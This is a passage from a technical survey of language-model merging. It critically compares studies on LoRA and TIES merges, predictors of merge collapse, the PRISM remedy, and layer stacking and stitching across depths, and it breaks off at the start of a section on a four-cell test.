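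Both studies found that plain averages of LoRA specialists get worse with long training, but their results for TIES differ. In Horoi and colleagues' adapter merges, TIES degraded the most. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models, higher LoRA rank (16 instead of 8) and constant learning rate could explain the different results. They also always kept half of each task vector's entries when using TIES, whereas Horoi and colleagues kept between 10% and 30%, tuned for each merge. Neither study isolates which of these differences is responsible.

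The benefit of overtraining is also less certain than it looks. The next table gives average accuracy over the four domains, first with every specialist at its own optimum and then with the best training length.

| Model size | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 20.6% → 23.6% | 28.7% → 30.9% | 28.6% → 31.1% |
| 2 billion | 33.5% → 40.5% | 39.6% → 43.7% | 36.5% → 39.5% |
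| 4 billion | 48.1% → 54.7% | 58.2% → 62.3% | 51.1% → 59.8% |

Kozodoi and colleagues chose the best of eight training lengths separately for each domain, so in most cases no single merged model achieved the second figure. The eight lengths included the optimum, so the second figure could not be lower than the first. Gains of two or three points may therefore be mostly luck, though the gain of 8.7 points for TIES in the largest model is harder to attribute to luck. When the specialists were overtrained, task arithmetic gave better merges than TIES, alone or combined with DARE, for the two larger models. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that TIES, with or without DARE, is best for overtrained specialists at every size.

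The choice of method mattered even more for safety. Plain averages of the largest models refused at most 25.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. A merged model can therefore keep much of its skill at other tasks and still lose most of what the safety specialist learned.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Horoi and colleagues found that LoRA vision specialists merged less well than fully fine-tuned ones, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters and so might be expected to keep specialists closer together. After 2,048 steps, the LoRA specialists were only about two points less accurate than the fully fine-tuned ones, but merging them with TIES gave a model 23 points less accurate than merging the fully fine-tuned ones did. However, the researchers trained the LoRA adapters at ten times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning,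 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank.

They also compared ranks from 16 to 256. Higher ranks gave more accurate merges at every training length and smaller declines after long training. This suggests that restricting a task to a few directions makes it harder to merge. But their scaling constant s fell from about 2.8 to 0.7 as the rank rose, which could also have helped.

Horoi and colleagues recommend merging LoRA adapters by averaging the products L R, rather than averaging L and R separately. Separate averaging adds unwanted products, L_A R_B and L_B R_A, as it does with the two matrices of an MLP. The thin matrices L and R also have arbitrary coordinates, like the values inside an attention head, because replacing L with L M and R with M⁻¹ R, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the LoRA update unchanged.

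Even the finished products may be hard to combine if the adapters write to different directions. KnOTS, a 2025 merging method, addresses this by using singular value decomposition to express all the updates in a common basis. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe it as the leading method for adapters in *Will it Merge?*, but their comparison on a Qwen model gave mixed results. They trained many adapters, each on one fact, and more of those facts survived every merge with plain averaging than with KnOTS. They suggest that resolving conflicts between adapters improves merging overall but slightly damages some updates that would otherwise have survived intact.

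### Tasks that do not merge

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that some tasks are incompatible whatever the merging method. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and T5 models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They then merged each model's eight specialists using five methods and measured how much of each specialist's accuracy the merge lost.

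The losses varied widely by task. The plain average of the Qwen2.5-7B specialists lost 1.6% of the specialist's accuracy on SST-2, which tests sentiment, but 75% on WNLI, which tests what pronouns refer to. The task had a statistically significant effect on the loss (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the merging method did not (p = 0.575). The method still made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B, where DARE lost 66% on average and plain averaging lost 22%.

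The plain average of the Qwen2.5-14B specialists scored 12.7% on WNLI, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. A score this far below chance suggests that the model often gave the opposite answer, or an answer in a form that the test did not recognise. The hidden states might still have contained the information needed to answer correctly.

To find out what predicts the losses, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They compared the losses with the distance between the two specialists' final hidden states on 40 inputs, and with four measures of conflict between their task vectors. Hidden-state distance correlated significantly with the loss for four of the five merging methods, all but DARE. None of the four conflict measures correlated significantly with the loss for any method.

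They report only p-values, but we can estimate the correlations from them. With 28 pairs, the lowest p-value for hidden states, 0.001, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the lowest for a weight measure, 0.085, to about 0.33. These correlations differ much less than you would expect from the labels "significant" and "not significant", and some of the difference may be chance. The pairs are also not independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them. The WNLI specialist's hidden states were far from those of nearly all the others, so this model alone could account for much of the hidden-state correlation.

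Cao and colleagues also used hidden-state distance to choose which specialists to merge. In a group of eight LoRA specialists based on Mistral-7B, they replaced the one that merged worst with specialists whose hidden states were closer to the others', and the worst loss in the group fell from 71% to less than 20%. The measure can therefore be useful for choosing specialists, although removing the task with the largest loss would tend to help anyway.

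### What the geometric bound proves

Cao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about distances. If two specialists' hidden states for the same input are a distance D apart, and a merged model replaces both with one vector, then the squared error is at least D²/4 for at least one specialist. The midpoint gives exactly this error for both, since it is D/2 from each state, and moving the vector closer to one state takes it further from the other.

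Three states at equal distances from each other form a triangle. Its centre is D/√3 from each corner, so the smallest possible worst error is D²/3. In d dimensions there can be up to d + 1 equidistant states, and the smallest possible worst error is then

D² × d / (2(d + 1))

which approaches D²/2 as d grows.

The theorem applies this to the average squared distance between specialists over many inputs. Let Δ² be the largest such value for any pair. Every merged model then has an average squared error of at least Δ²/4 for some specialist. By the theorem, some merge also has an error of at most Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)). The paper's introduction gives this second value as a lower bound for every merge, but in the theorem it is an upper bound on the best merge's error. For two specialists with hidden states of 2,000 numbers, the value is almost Δ²/2, while their midpoint has an error of only Δ²/4.

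The proof of the second part also has a gap. It assumes that all weighted averages of the specialists have the same low loss, and infers that the hidden states of these averaged models are averages of the specialists' hidden states. This does not follow, because two models can have the same loss with quite different hidden states. Where cross-task linearity holds, it would approximately fill the gap. Even then, the best mixing shares may differ between inputs, while a merged model uses the same shares for every input.

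The lower bound of Δ²/4 has neither problem. It applies to any method that produces a single vector per input, including averaging layer outputs. However, it does not limit accuracy. A perfect router that sends every math text to the math specialist and every code text to the code specialist loses no accuracy in either domain. Yet its hidden states differ from the math specialist's on code texts and from the code specialist's on math texts, so its error still satisfies the bound. Most of that error comes from mismatches with each specialist on texts where that specialist's answers aren't needed.

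### Predicting collapse from the size of the changes

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign in the weights instead. They tested 22 merges of two to eight specialists from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Some of these specialists had been trained much more heavily than in a typical fine-tuning run.

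They merged only the MLPs and left the other weights at their base values. In most merges, they first shrank all the task vectors to the length of the shortest one. They then averaged the task vectors, multiplied the average by a coefficient c, and added the result to the base model. By default c is 1/K, where K is the number of specialists, so a merge of two adds only a quarter of each rescaled task vector.

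Some models merged badly even after this little fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5-7B math and code specialists scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, and their base model scored 82.8%, but the merge scored 22.0%. In a separate evaluation with different prompts, the merge scored 69.2% at c = 0.3, 23.0% at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 1 (the full average).

Their score starts from the variance of the task vectors across specialists. If τ_k is the change that specialist k made to one weight, after any rescaling, the interference at that weight is

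I = (1/K) Σ τ_k² − ( (1/K) Σ τ_k )²

If the disagreements between specialists behave like independent noise, averaging K task vectors leaves noise of size √(I/K), which the coefficient c then multiplies. The score is c √(Ī/K), where Ī is the average of I over the merged weights. For two specialists, I is (τ_A − τ_B)²/4, so the score is proportional to the distance between their MLP weights.

Lee and colleagues called a merge destructive if its average accuracy on six benchmarks was more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. The team set the threshold using nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of 14 more in advance and got 12 right.

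The table below shows some of the merges. Scores are in thousandths, so the threshold is 1.9. The opposite-signs column gives the share of interference that comes from specialists changing a weight in opposite directions.

| Merged specialists | Score | Opposite signs | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Japanese and biomedical | 5.19 | 34% | 56.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math and code | 4.25 | 29% | 68.0% | 49.5% |
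| Qwen2.5-7B, math and finance | 0.65 | 4% | 68.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code and instruction-tuned code | 0.19 | 1% | 68.1% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, math and chat | 0.23 | 35% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math, code and general instructions | 0.04 | 44% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, eight lightly trained specialists | 0.003 | 72% | 68.1% | 68.0% |

Destructive merges tended to have less sign conflict between the models' weight changes than harmless ones, so opposite signs were a misleading signal of incompatibility. Short fine-tuning runs can change weights in unrelated directions, which produces a lot of sign conflict, but the changes are too small to do much harm.

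The two destructive merges that the score missed had low variance because their specialists had made large changes in nearly the same direction. Measuring the size of the changes, without subtracting what the specialists had in common, separated destructive merges from harmless ones in all 22 cases. The smallest value for a destructive merge was 21 times the largest value for a harmless one. In these experiments, the size of the changes predicted collapse better than the disagreement between specialists did.

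The clearest example is the merge of the code model with its own instruction-tuned version. These two specialists are so similar that averaging all their weights should work about as well as using either one. But with c = 0.5, the merged MLPs are roughly halfway between those of the base model and the code model, and they are combined with the base model's attention weights. The merge fails mainly because one specialist is incompatible with its base, not because the two specialists are incompatible with each other.

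Adding a general instruction specialist to the math and code merge made it harmless, and the score fell to about a hundredth of its previous value. This suggests that conflict between math and code was not the main problem. The third specialist probably had a much shorter task vector, so the rescaling shrank the other two vectors to match.

Lee and colleagues also reduced the math and code task vectors to their strongest directions, to imitate LoRA. The merged model then averaged 65.1% on the six benchmarks at rank 8 and 63.2% at rank 128, compared with 49.5% for the full task vectors. Lower ranks did better here but worse in Horoi and colleagues' experiments. Both results can hold because reducing the rank of a finished task vector removes part of the change, while training an adapter at low rank doesn't necessarily make the change smaller.

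### Crossing the threshold through further training

In a controlled test of the score, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a constant learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much training doubled it. After a billion tokens per specialist, the score was 0.7 thousandths and the merge averaged 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. At this rate, the score would have crossed the threshold after about 7.5 billion tokens.

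They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for about a billion more tokens. Both specialists got better at predicting text in their own domains, but the score rose to 5.19 thousandths. The merge collapsed, as Lee and colleagues had predicted, and scored 20 points below the base model. The number of training tokens therefore predicts compatibility poorly unless one also knows the learning rate.

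This is the clearest evidence that further training can improve specialists and ruin their merge, but it doesn't fully explain why the merge fails. The six benchmarks test general abilities in English, and Lee and colleagues report each specialist's progress only in its own domain. If training at the higher rate made the specialists lose general skills, some of the drop may have occurred before the merge.

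Lee and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks every change towards zero by an amount that depends on the interference in its layer. Changes smaller than this amount become zero, though PRISM always keeps at least the largest 0.1%. On the Qwen2.5-7B math and code merge, it raised the six-benchmark average from 49.5% to 67.8%.

PRISM mostly achieves this by staying close to the base model, which scored 68.0%. Its update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average's, and shrinking the plain average's update evenly to the same length gave 68.1%. PRISM beat the base model on one set of coding tests, HumanEval, scoring 65.9% compared with 62.8%. On competition math, however, it scored 30.2%, below both the base model's 38.2% and the math specialist's 53.6%. PRISM therefore prevents the collapse but does not combine most of what the specialists learned.

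### Do hidden states or weights predict failure?

Cao and colleagues found that conflict between weights did not predict failure, while Lee and colleagues predicted most failures from weights alone. These findings are compatible because the papers measured different properties of the weights. Cao and colleagues' four weight measures are all ratios or angles, so they measure disagreement relative to size and stay the same if both task vectors double in length. Lee and colleagues also found such relative measures unhelpful. Their score doubles when the task vectors double in length, and larger weight changes usually increase hidden-state distance as well.

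The specialists also differed. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on fairly similar tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues' scores ranged over a factor of more than 2,000. When changes differ that much in size, size can easily outweigh every other factor. Among specialists with changes of similar size, which inputs the changes affect may matter more, and hidden states show this more directly.

The papers also define failure differently. Cao and colleagues compare a merged model with each specialist on that specialist's own task, while Lee and colleagues compare it with the base model on general benchmarks. A merge that erased everything the specialists learned would therefore be harmless by Lee and colleagues' definition, even though it could be a collapse by Cao and colleagues'. Many of Lee and colleagues' harmless merges performed almost exactly as well as the base model, so a low value of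 their score identifies merges that are safe but not necessarily useful. Computing that score for the 28 GLUE pairs would show whether hidden states add any information beyond it.

### Does mergeability belong to one model or to a pair?

If some specialists merge well with almost anything, developers could test each one separately. Rahamim and colleagues argue that this is largely true. In their main experiment, they trained 639 LoRA adapters, each to correct one wrong answer by Llama-3.2-3B. They repeatedly merged each adapter with 50 others chosen at random, and defined its mergeability as the share of merges in which the model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

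The scores varied more than they would have if every adapter had the same chance of surviving. Facts that the base model was already close to answering correctly survived better than facts it was far from answering correctly. Rahamim and colleagues then combined the adapters that had survived every merge with groups of adapters that merged well or badly. The survivors' accuracy stayed nearly constant whatever the group, so the researchers conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the individual update.

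This test favours their conclusion. Adapters that still worked after every random merge are the least likely to depend on which adapters they are merged with, so adapters with middling scores would have been a harder test. Merging with 50 others also averages out any conflict with one of them. Plain averaging would leave each adapter with about 2% of its strength, which is more likely to be enough for a fact the base model can almost produce on its own.

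They found a similar pattern with adapters for 81 whole tasks. The adapters that merged well tended to be for tasks the base model already did well. But this relationship is partly built into the measure. If a merge erased every adapter, the model would still have the base model's accuracy, so the tasks the base model does well would still get high scores. The length of the task vectors was generally a poor predictor of how well adapters merged, but the adapters that merged worst had unusually large updates, which fits Lee and colleagues' results.

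Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that how well a model merges depends on which model it is merged with and on the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on 20 image classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they computed 28 measures of how the two models relate, based on their weights, hidden states and gradients. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict how much accuracy the merged model would keep, and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

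Correlations between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so the measures explained at most about half of the variation. On average, two merging methods shared 64% of their five most important measures. Some measures predicted success with one method and failure with another. The most consistent signal was agreement between the two models' gradients, which are the directions in which further training would change each model.

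Zhou and colleagues' results are good evidence that mergeability depends on the merging method. They are less direct evidence about whether it depends on a model's partner, because a measure computed for a pair can mostly reflect one unusual model. The two studies also merged different numbers of models, and an effect specific to one partner is much easier to detect in a pair than in a group of 51.

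One could separate the two explanations by fitting the results for all pairs with

p_AB = m + a_A + a_B + e_AB

where p_AB is the share of accuracy that the merge of A and B keeps, m is the average over all pairs, a_A and a_B are the contributions of the individual models, and e_AB is what remains for that particular pair. If the individual contributions explained nearly all the variation, developers could screen models one at a time. An overlong task vector would mostly lower a model's own contribution, because it does harm with almost any partner. Two models that need opposite changes to the same weights would instead have a low value of e_AB, and testing either of them with other partners would not reveal the problem.

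## Why outputs from distant depths rarely mix

Most methods for combining separately fine-tuned models pair corresponding layers. Pairing layers from different depths adds a difficulty unrelated to fine-tuning, because hidden states also change from layer to layer within a single model. Their norms grow, they come to represent different things, and each layer's update depends on what earlier layers have added.

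### Hidden states grow with depth

Suppose an early hidden state has length 10, a late one has length 200, and the two are perpendicular. With their directions as axes, their average is (5, 100), which points within three degrees of the late state. Normalisation in the next layer can't correct this imbalance because it rescales the whole average. Dividing each vector by its own length before averaging would give both equal weight.

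Measured growth is often smaller than in this example. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analysed, hidden states grew 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports 8.8-fold growth over five sampled layers of a Llama model. At each of those layers, the hidden states of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as Llama's, so unrelated models can differ in scale even at matching depths. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that growth rates also vary between models of the same family.

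The residual stream grows partly because layers add their outputs to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that the sum of L independent updates of length 1 has an expected squared length of L, so its length is about √L. Later layers must therefore write longer updates to have as much influence as earlier ones. If every layer writes a perpendicular update that is a fixed fraction r of the stream's length, the stream grows exponentially, by a factor of √(1 + r²) per layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, measured an average factor of about 1.045 per layer in GPT-2 XL, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3 and roughly eightfold growth over the model's 48 layers.

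The same mismatch affects the updates. A layer normalises its input, so the length of its update doesn't depend on how long the stream is. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can therefore match the stream's scale only on average. In the illustration, with r at 0.3, the early layer writes an update of length 3 and the late layer one of length 60. Moving the late layer to the early position would add an update six times as long as the stream there, while the early layer's update would barely change the stream at the late position.

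*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports signs of this scale in the weights of 16 language models. The learned gains that multiply each MLP's normalised input grow with depth, and in LLaMA-2 7B about 99% of their entries follow the same upward trend. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the gains as a code for the layer's position. A simpler explanation is that late layers need large gains to write updates large enough to matter, because training penalises large weights elsewhere. Under either explanation, a layer moved to a new depth keeps gains suited to its old one.

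The length of a hidden state also depends on the token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden state of the start-of-text token reached a length of about 594 by layer 5, stayed there until layer 20, and fell to 248 by layer 27. In the middle layers, it was about 14 times as long as the hidden states of other tokens. A single correction factor per layer, fitted to ordinary tokens, would be badly wrong for the start-of-text token.

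### What hidden states represent at each depth

Correcting the lengths doesn't help if the two hidden states represent different things. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of language models using RSA, a score for how well the distances between inputs in one model match those in the other. The score was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the same words in scrambled order. But in the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. Early hidden states therefore seem to mostly reflect which words are present, while deeper ones depend more on meaning and sentence structure.

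The most generally useful features are usually somewhat past the middle layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families, and in every model these intermediate layers gave better results than the final layer.

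In the later layers, the hidden state increasingly represents the next token. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) applied the final output matrix of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models to their intermediate hidden states, a method known as the logit lens. Over the first half of the layers, the resulting predictions moved little towards the model's final prediction. They propose that processing happens in four overlapping stages: joining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and removing information that would blur the final prediction.

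In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model for only the early part of a text, the computations for later tokens hardly changed, apart from a few layers near the top. The second half therefore seems to work mostly on the prediction at the current token. The main experiments used only ten maths problems, but other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

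In the text "Paris is the capital of", an early hidden state at the last token mostly represents the word "of", while a late one mostly represents the prediction "France". Averaging them weakens both. Early layers given this average would receive a prediction they don't normally process, and the final layers would receive a weaker prediction than usual.

### Each update depends on earlier ones

Two hidden states can have suitable lengths and related content, and the order of the layers can still matter. Let u_1(h) and u_2(h) be the updates that two neighbouring layers write when they receive h, and let J_1 and J_2 be the matrices of derivatives of these updates. If the updates are small, then to first order the results are:

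| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | h + u_1 + u_2 + J_2 u_1 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 | h + u_1 + u_2 + J_1 u_2 |
| Both on the same input, updates added | h + u_1 + u_2 |
| Layer 2 only | h + u_2 |

J_2 u_1 is the part of layer 2's update that depends on layer 1 having run first. Swapping the layers replaces this term, while deleting layer 1 removes both this term and u_1. If the J terms are small, swapping should do less harm than deleting, as Lad and colleagues found for middle layers.

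For some computations, the J term accounts for nearly all of the result. Suppose an early layer joins "New" and "York" into one name, and a later layer adds facts about the city. If the later layer runs first, it receives only "York" and may add nothing useful. The number of possible pairwise dependencies also grows quickly with distance, from one for two layers to 190 for 20 layers.

Csordás and colleagues measured these dependencies by removing one layer's update from the input of each later layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, strong direct effects were rare and sometimes linked distant layers. When they skipped whole layers and let the change carry forward, skipping layers in the first half affected later updates much more than skipping layers in the second half. A late layer can therefore be important for the prediction even though few other layers depend on it.

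### How much rearrangement a model tolerates

Residual connections limit all three problems between neighbouring layers, because each layer usually changes only part of the vector it receives. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised a transformer's perplexity. Earlier work had found the same for ResNets, but not for convolutional networks without residual connections. When Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. The exceptions were changing the first layer and, in Pythia, swapping the last two, which ruined the models' predictions.

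Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged longer runs of layers in Llama 2 and BERT. Performance declined gradually when they skipped the middle layers, reversed them or ran them in random order. Random order reduced performance less than reversal, and skipping reduced it most. Performance fell furthest on maths and abstract reasoning, which suggests that these tasks depend more on each layer building on earlier ones.

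One of their tests comes close to mixing outputs across depths. They gave M middle layers the same input and averaged the results. Most benchmarks declined gradually, but performance on grade-school maths problems fell sharply. Because each layer's result includes its input h, the average is

h + (1/M) (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

so every update shrinks to 1/M of its normal size. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved the results, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to M. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input. The formula offers a simpler explanation, which is that about M passes are needed to restore the updates to their full size. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

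The most harmful change Sun and colleagues tested was replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one. But running a block of layers twice can help. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, without training, by repeating a block around layers 18 to 22. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers. Repeating a block keeps every original layer, while copying the centre layer throughout the middle discards the others, so these results are consistent with Sun and colleagues'.

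Westerhoff and colleagues also found limits to this flexibility. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, accuracy collapsed when they repeated or removed blocks that crossed layer 6, but removing blocks after layer 25 did little harm. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), which searched for a separate path through the layers for each input, found that successful paths almost never skipped the earliest layers.

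Even in the middle layers, small changes can matter for individual answers. Westerhoff and colleagues searched for combinations of skipped and repeated blocks that corrected a model's wrong answers. Undoing one of the changes usually made the answer wrong again. Some of these corrections may be luck, since the search tried many combinations and kept those that gave the right answer. Still, rearranged layers can compute something different even when average accuracy stays stable.

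The length of the gap also matters. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. When the method avoided removing consecutive layers, the model kept 94% of its original score on grade-school maths and 60% on coding. When consecutive removals were allowed, these figures fell to 40% and 8%. The exact numbers may not apply to ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right.

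These experiments are good evidence that nearby middle layers use almost the same coordinates, but they are not evidence that the first layers will mix with the last ones. Multi-layer routing reached only two layers up, which is within the range where mixing is most plausible.

### Stitching early layers to late ones

A trained stitch can correct differences in scale and coordinates, which makes it easier to see whether differences in content and unfinished computation still cause problems. *Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) joined pairs of language models from the OPT and Pythia families, as well as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear stitch to predict the next token and kept both models frozen. Over a range of positions at equal relative depth, the joined models had only slightly higher loss than the originals.

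Baek and colleagues then varied the two depths independently. The embedding layer was extremely hard to stitch to any other part of another model. Middle layers worked reasonably well in many positions, but results got worse towards the late layers. Hidden states from the middle of one model could even enter another near its beginning, as when layers 0–15 of Pythia-410M fed layers 2–23 of Pythia-1.4B. They conclude that middle hidden states still contain some information about individual tokens, and that the stitch can recover it.

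This direction is also easier because the joined model in that example has 38 layers, so the upper part can repeat work that the lower part has already done. When an embedding enters late in a model, too few layers remain to do the work of the ones it skipped, and a linear stitch can't replace the skipped layers. Hidden states from late layers may instead have lost information that the receiving layers need.

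Csordás and colleagues tested similarity across depths without running a joined model, by fitting linear maps from every layer of a smaller Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 12 of a 24-layer model therefore corresponds better to layer 24 of a 48-layer model than to layer 12. Specialists fine-tuned from the same base model have the same number of layers, so layers at the same relative depth also have the same layer number, and combining those is the natural place to start.

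Image models can bridge larger gaps if the stitch is more powerful. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined very low layers to very high ones across different architectures. This required three changes to the usual method:

- resizing the grid of image positions by interpolation, so that it fits the receiving layers
- replacing the linear stitch with a nonlinear one
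- passing the data through a narrow middle section in the stitch, to save computation

With these changes, the lower layers of a ResNet-50 could feed the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, with ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original models. However, a nonlinear stitch trained on the task can compute some of what the missing layers would have computed, so this result is weak evidence that layer outputs can be reused directly or averaged.

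CKA is a poor guide to which depths to join. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) took a set of stitches that worked well between a small and a large Swin model and checked how many of them different measures would have selected. Using CKA would have selected 5.5% of them, compared with 88.9% for their own method, which trains a simple classifier at each depth and compares the class probabilities. Their method probably does better because it compares information relevant to the task, but it needs labelled data, and the stitched networks went through further fine-tuning.

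### Stacking layers from several specialists

Hobbyists have long built models by stacking layers from several others, which is called "frankenmerging". The simplest versions keep every layer at its original depth. For example, *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) places the lower layers of an aligned model under the upper layers of its base model. More complex versions repeat or reorder layers, which allows far too many arrangements to test by hand.

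In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated the search. They combined specialists fine-tuned from Mistral-7B to build a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. Two such specialists have 64 layers between them, so there are around 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths of even 60 steps. To reduce this number, they listed all of model A's layers followed by all of model B's, repeated the list three times, and let the search include or leave out each of the 192 entries. They required the path to begin with A's first layer and end with A's last.

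An evolutionary algorithm then ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates each. It also chose a factor W_ij for scaling the hidden state on its way from layer i to layer j. Mistral normalises the input to each part of a layer, so this factor has little effect on the first update that the layer computes. If the scaled vector also continues along the residual stream, the main effect is to change how much weight the new updates have relative to the old ones:

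h_next ≈ W_ij h + u_j(h)

One would expect to need this correction if a layer's updates are too large or too small for their new position. When Akiba and colleagues set all the factors to 1 in an evolved model, its performance fell by more than 20%. They didn't search for a new path without scaling, so the drop may overstate how necessary scaling is.

| Model | Maths in Japanese | General Japanese |
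|---|---|---|
| Japanese specialist | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Better of the two maths specialists | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Stack made with a standard recipe | 0.0% | 16.1 |
| Evolved stack | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Best specialist after fine-tuning on the search data | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Evolved weight merge | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Evolved stack of the weight merge and the Japanese specialist | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The evolved stack improved on its source models at Japanese maths, though it did worse than either of them at general Japanese. It also did worse than the weight merge on both tests, despite having about 10 billion parameters to the merge's 7 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the merge used all three specialists and the stack used only two. The evolved path for the best model was fairly conservative, running through nearly all of the first model's layers before alternating between the two models.

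Su and Geiping (2025), in *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself*, ran a narrower search with maths, code and general instruction specialists based on Llama-2-13B. At each depth, the search could use one or more of the three corresponding layers and set their order, and it also scaled the output. In 1,000 trials, no arrangement beat the best specialist at maths or code.

The best mixed stack scored 54.7% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for the best specialist. But repeating layers of the general specialist alone gave 54.8%, so the improvement probably didn't come from combining skills. Both stacks were also much worse at coding than the general specialist. On one set of programming problems, the general specialist scored 33.4%, the mixed stack 12.4% and the stack with repeated layers 16.8%.

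Stacking corresponding layers has a built-in problem. Suppose two specialists' updates are the base model's update u_0 plus their own changes, d_A and d_B. Ignoring the effect of the first layer on the second, running both gives

h + 2u_0 + d_A + d_B

so the base update counts twice, whereas averaging the two outputs would count it once. A scaling factor can reduce the total but can't remove only the duplicate. This may do little harm on tasks that tolerate repeated layers, but it could disrupt step-by-step calculation.

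Su and Geiping had more success with Japanese maths. When they searched with only the maths specialist and a Japanese one, the stack solved 21.6% of 250 test problems, compared with 16.4% for a weight merge of the same two models and 8.8% for the better model alone. The stack's lead over the weight merge was 13 problems. With the original three specialists, the weight merge did slightly better than the stack (17.6% versus 15.2%). Stacking can therefore combine skills, but the search never moved a layer away from its original depth, so the failure at maths and code is not evidence about mixing distant depths.

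## When late layers depend on their own model's early layers

One model's late layers may work poorly after another model's early layers, even when the two models share a base and match in depth and coordinates. This can happen if fine-tuning changed the early layers to write something new into the residual stream and the late layers to use it. When those late layers are run after the base model's early layers, they receive an ordinary hidden state without it.

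Suppose the late layers only take the dot product of the hidden state with a weight vector. In the base model, the hidden state is u and the weight vector is w. Fine-tuning changes them to u + d and w + v. Switching from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones changes the output by v·u on the base model's hidden state and by v·(u + d) on the fine-tuned model's. These two changes differ by v·d.

Let u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), so the second entry is a feature that only the fine-tuned early layers produce. If v = (3, 0), the new weights rely on a feature that the base model already computes, and they add 3 to the output after either set of early layers. If v = (0, 3), they add 3 after the fine-tuned early layers and nothing after the base ones. The late weights change by the same amount both times, but only the first change is useful in another model.

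### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this difference in real language models. The test cuts a base model B and a descendant D (any model trained further from B) at the same depth, usually about 60% of the way up. It then runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Let U_B and U_D be the hidden states at the cut, L_B and L_D the late layers, and Y the output score. The two effects of replacing the late layers, and their difference, are

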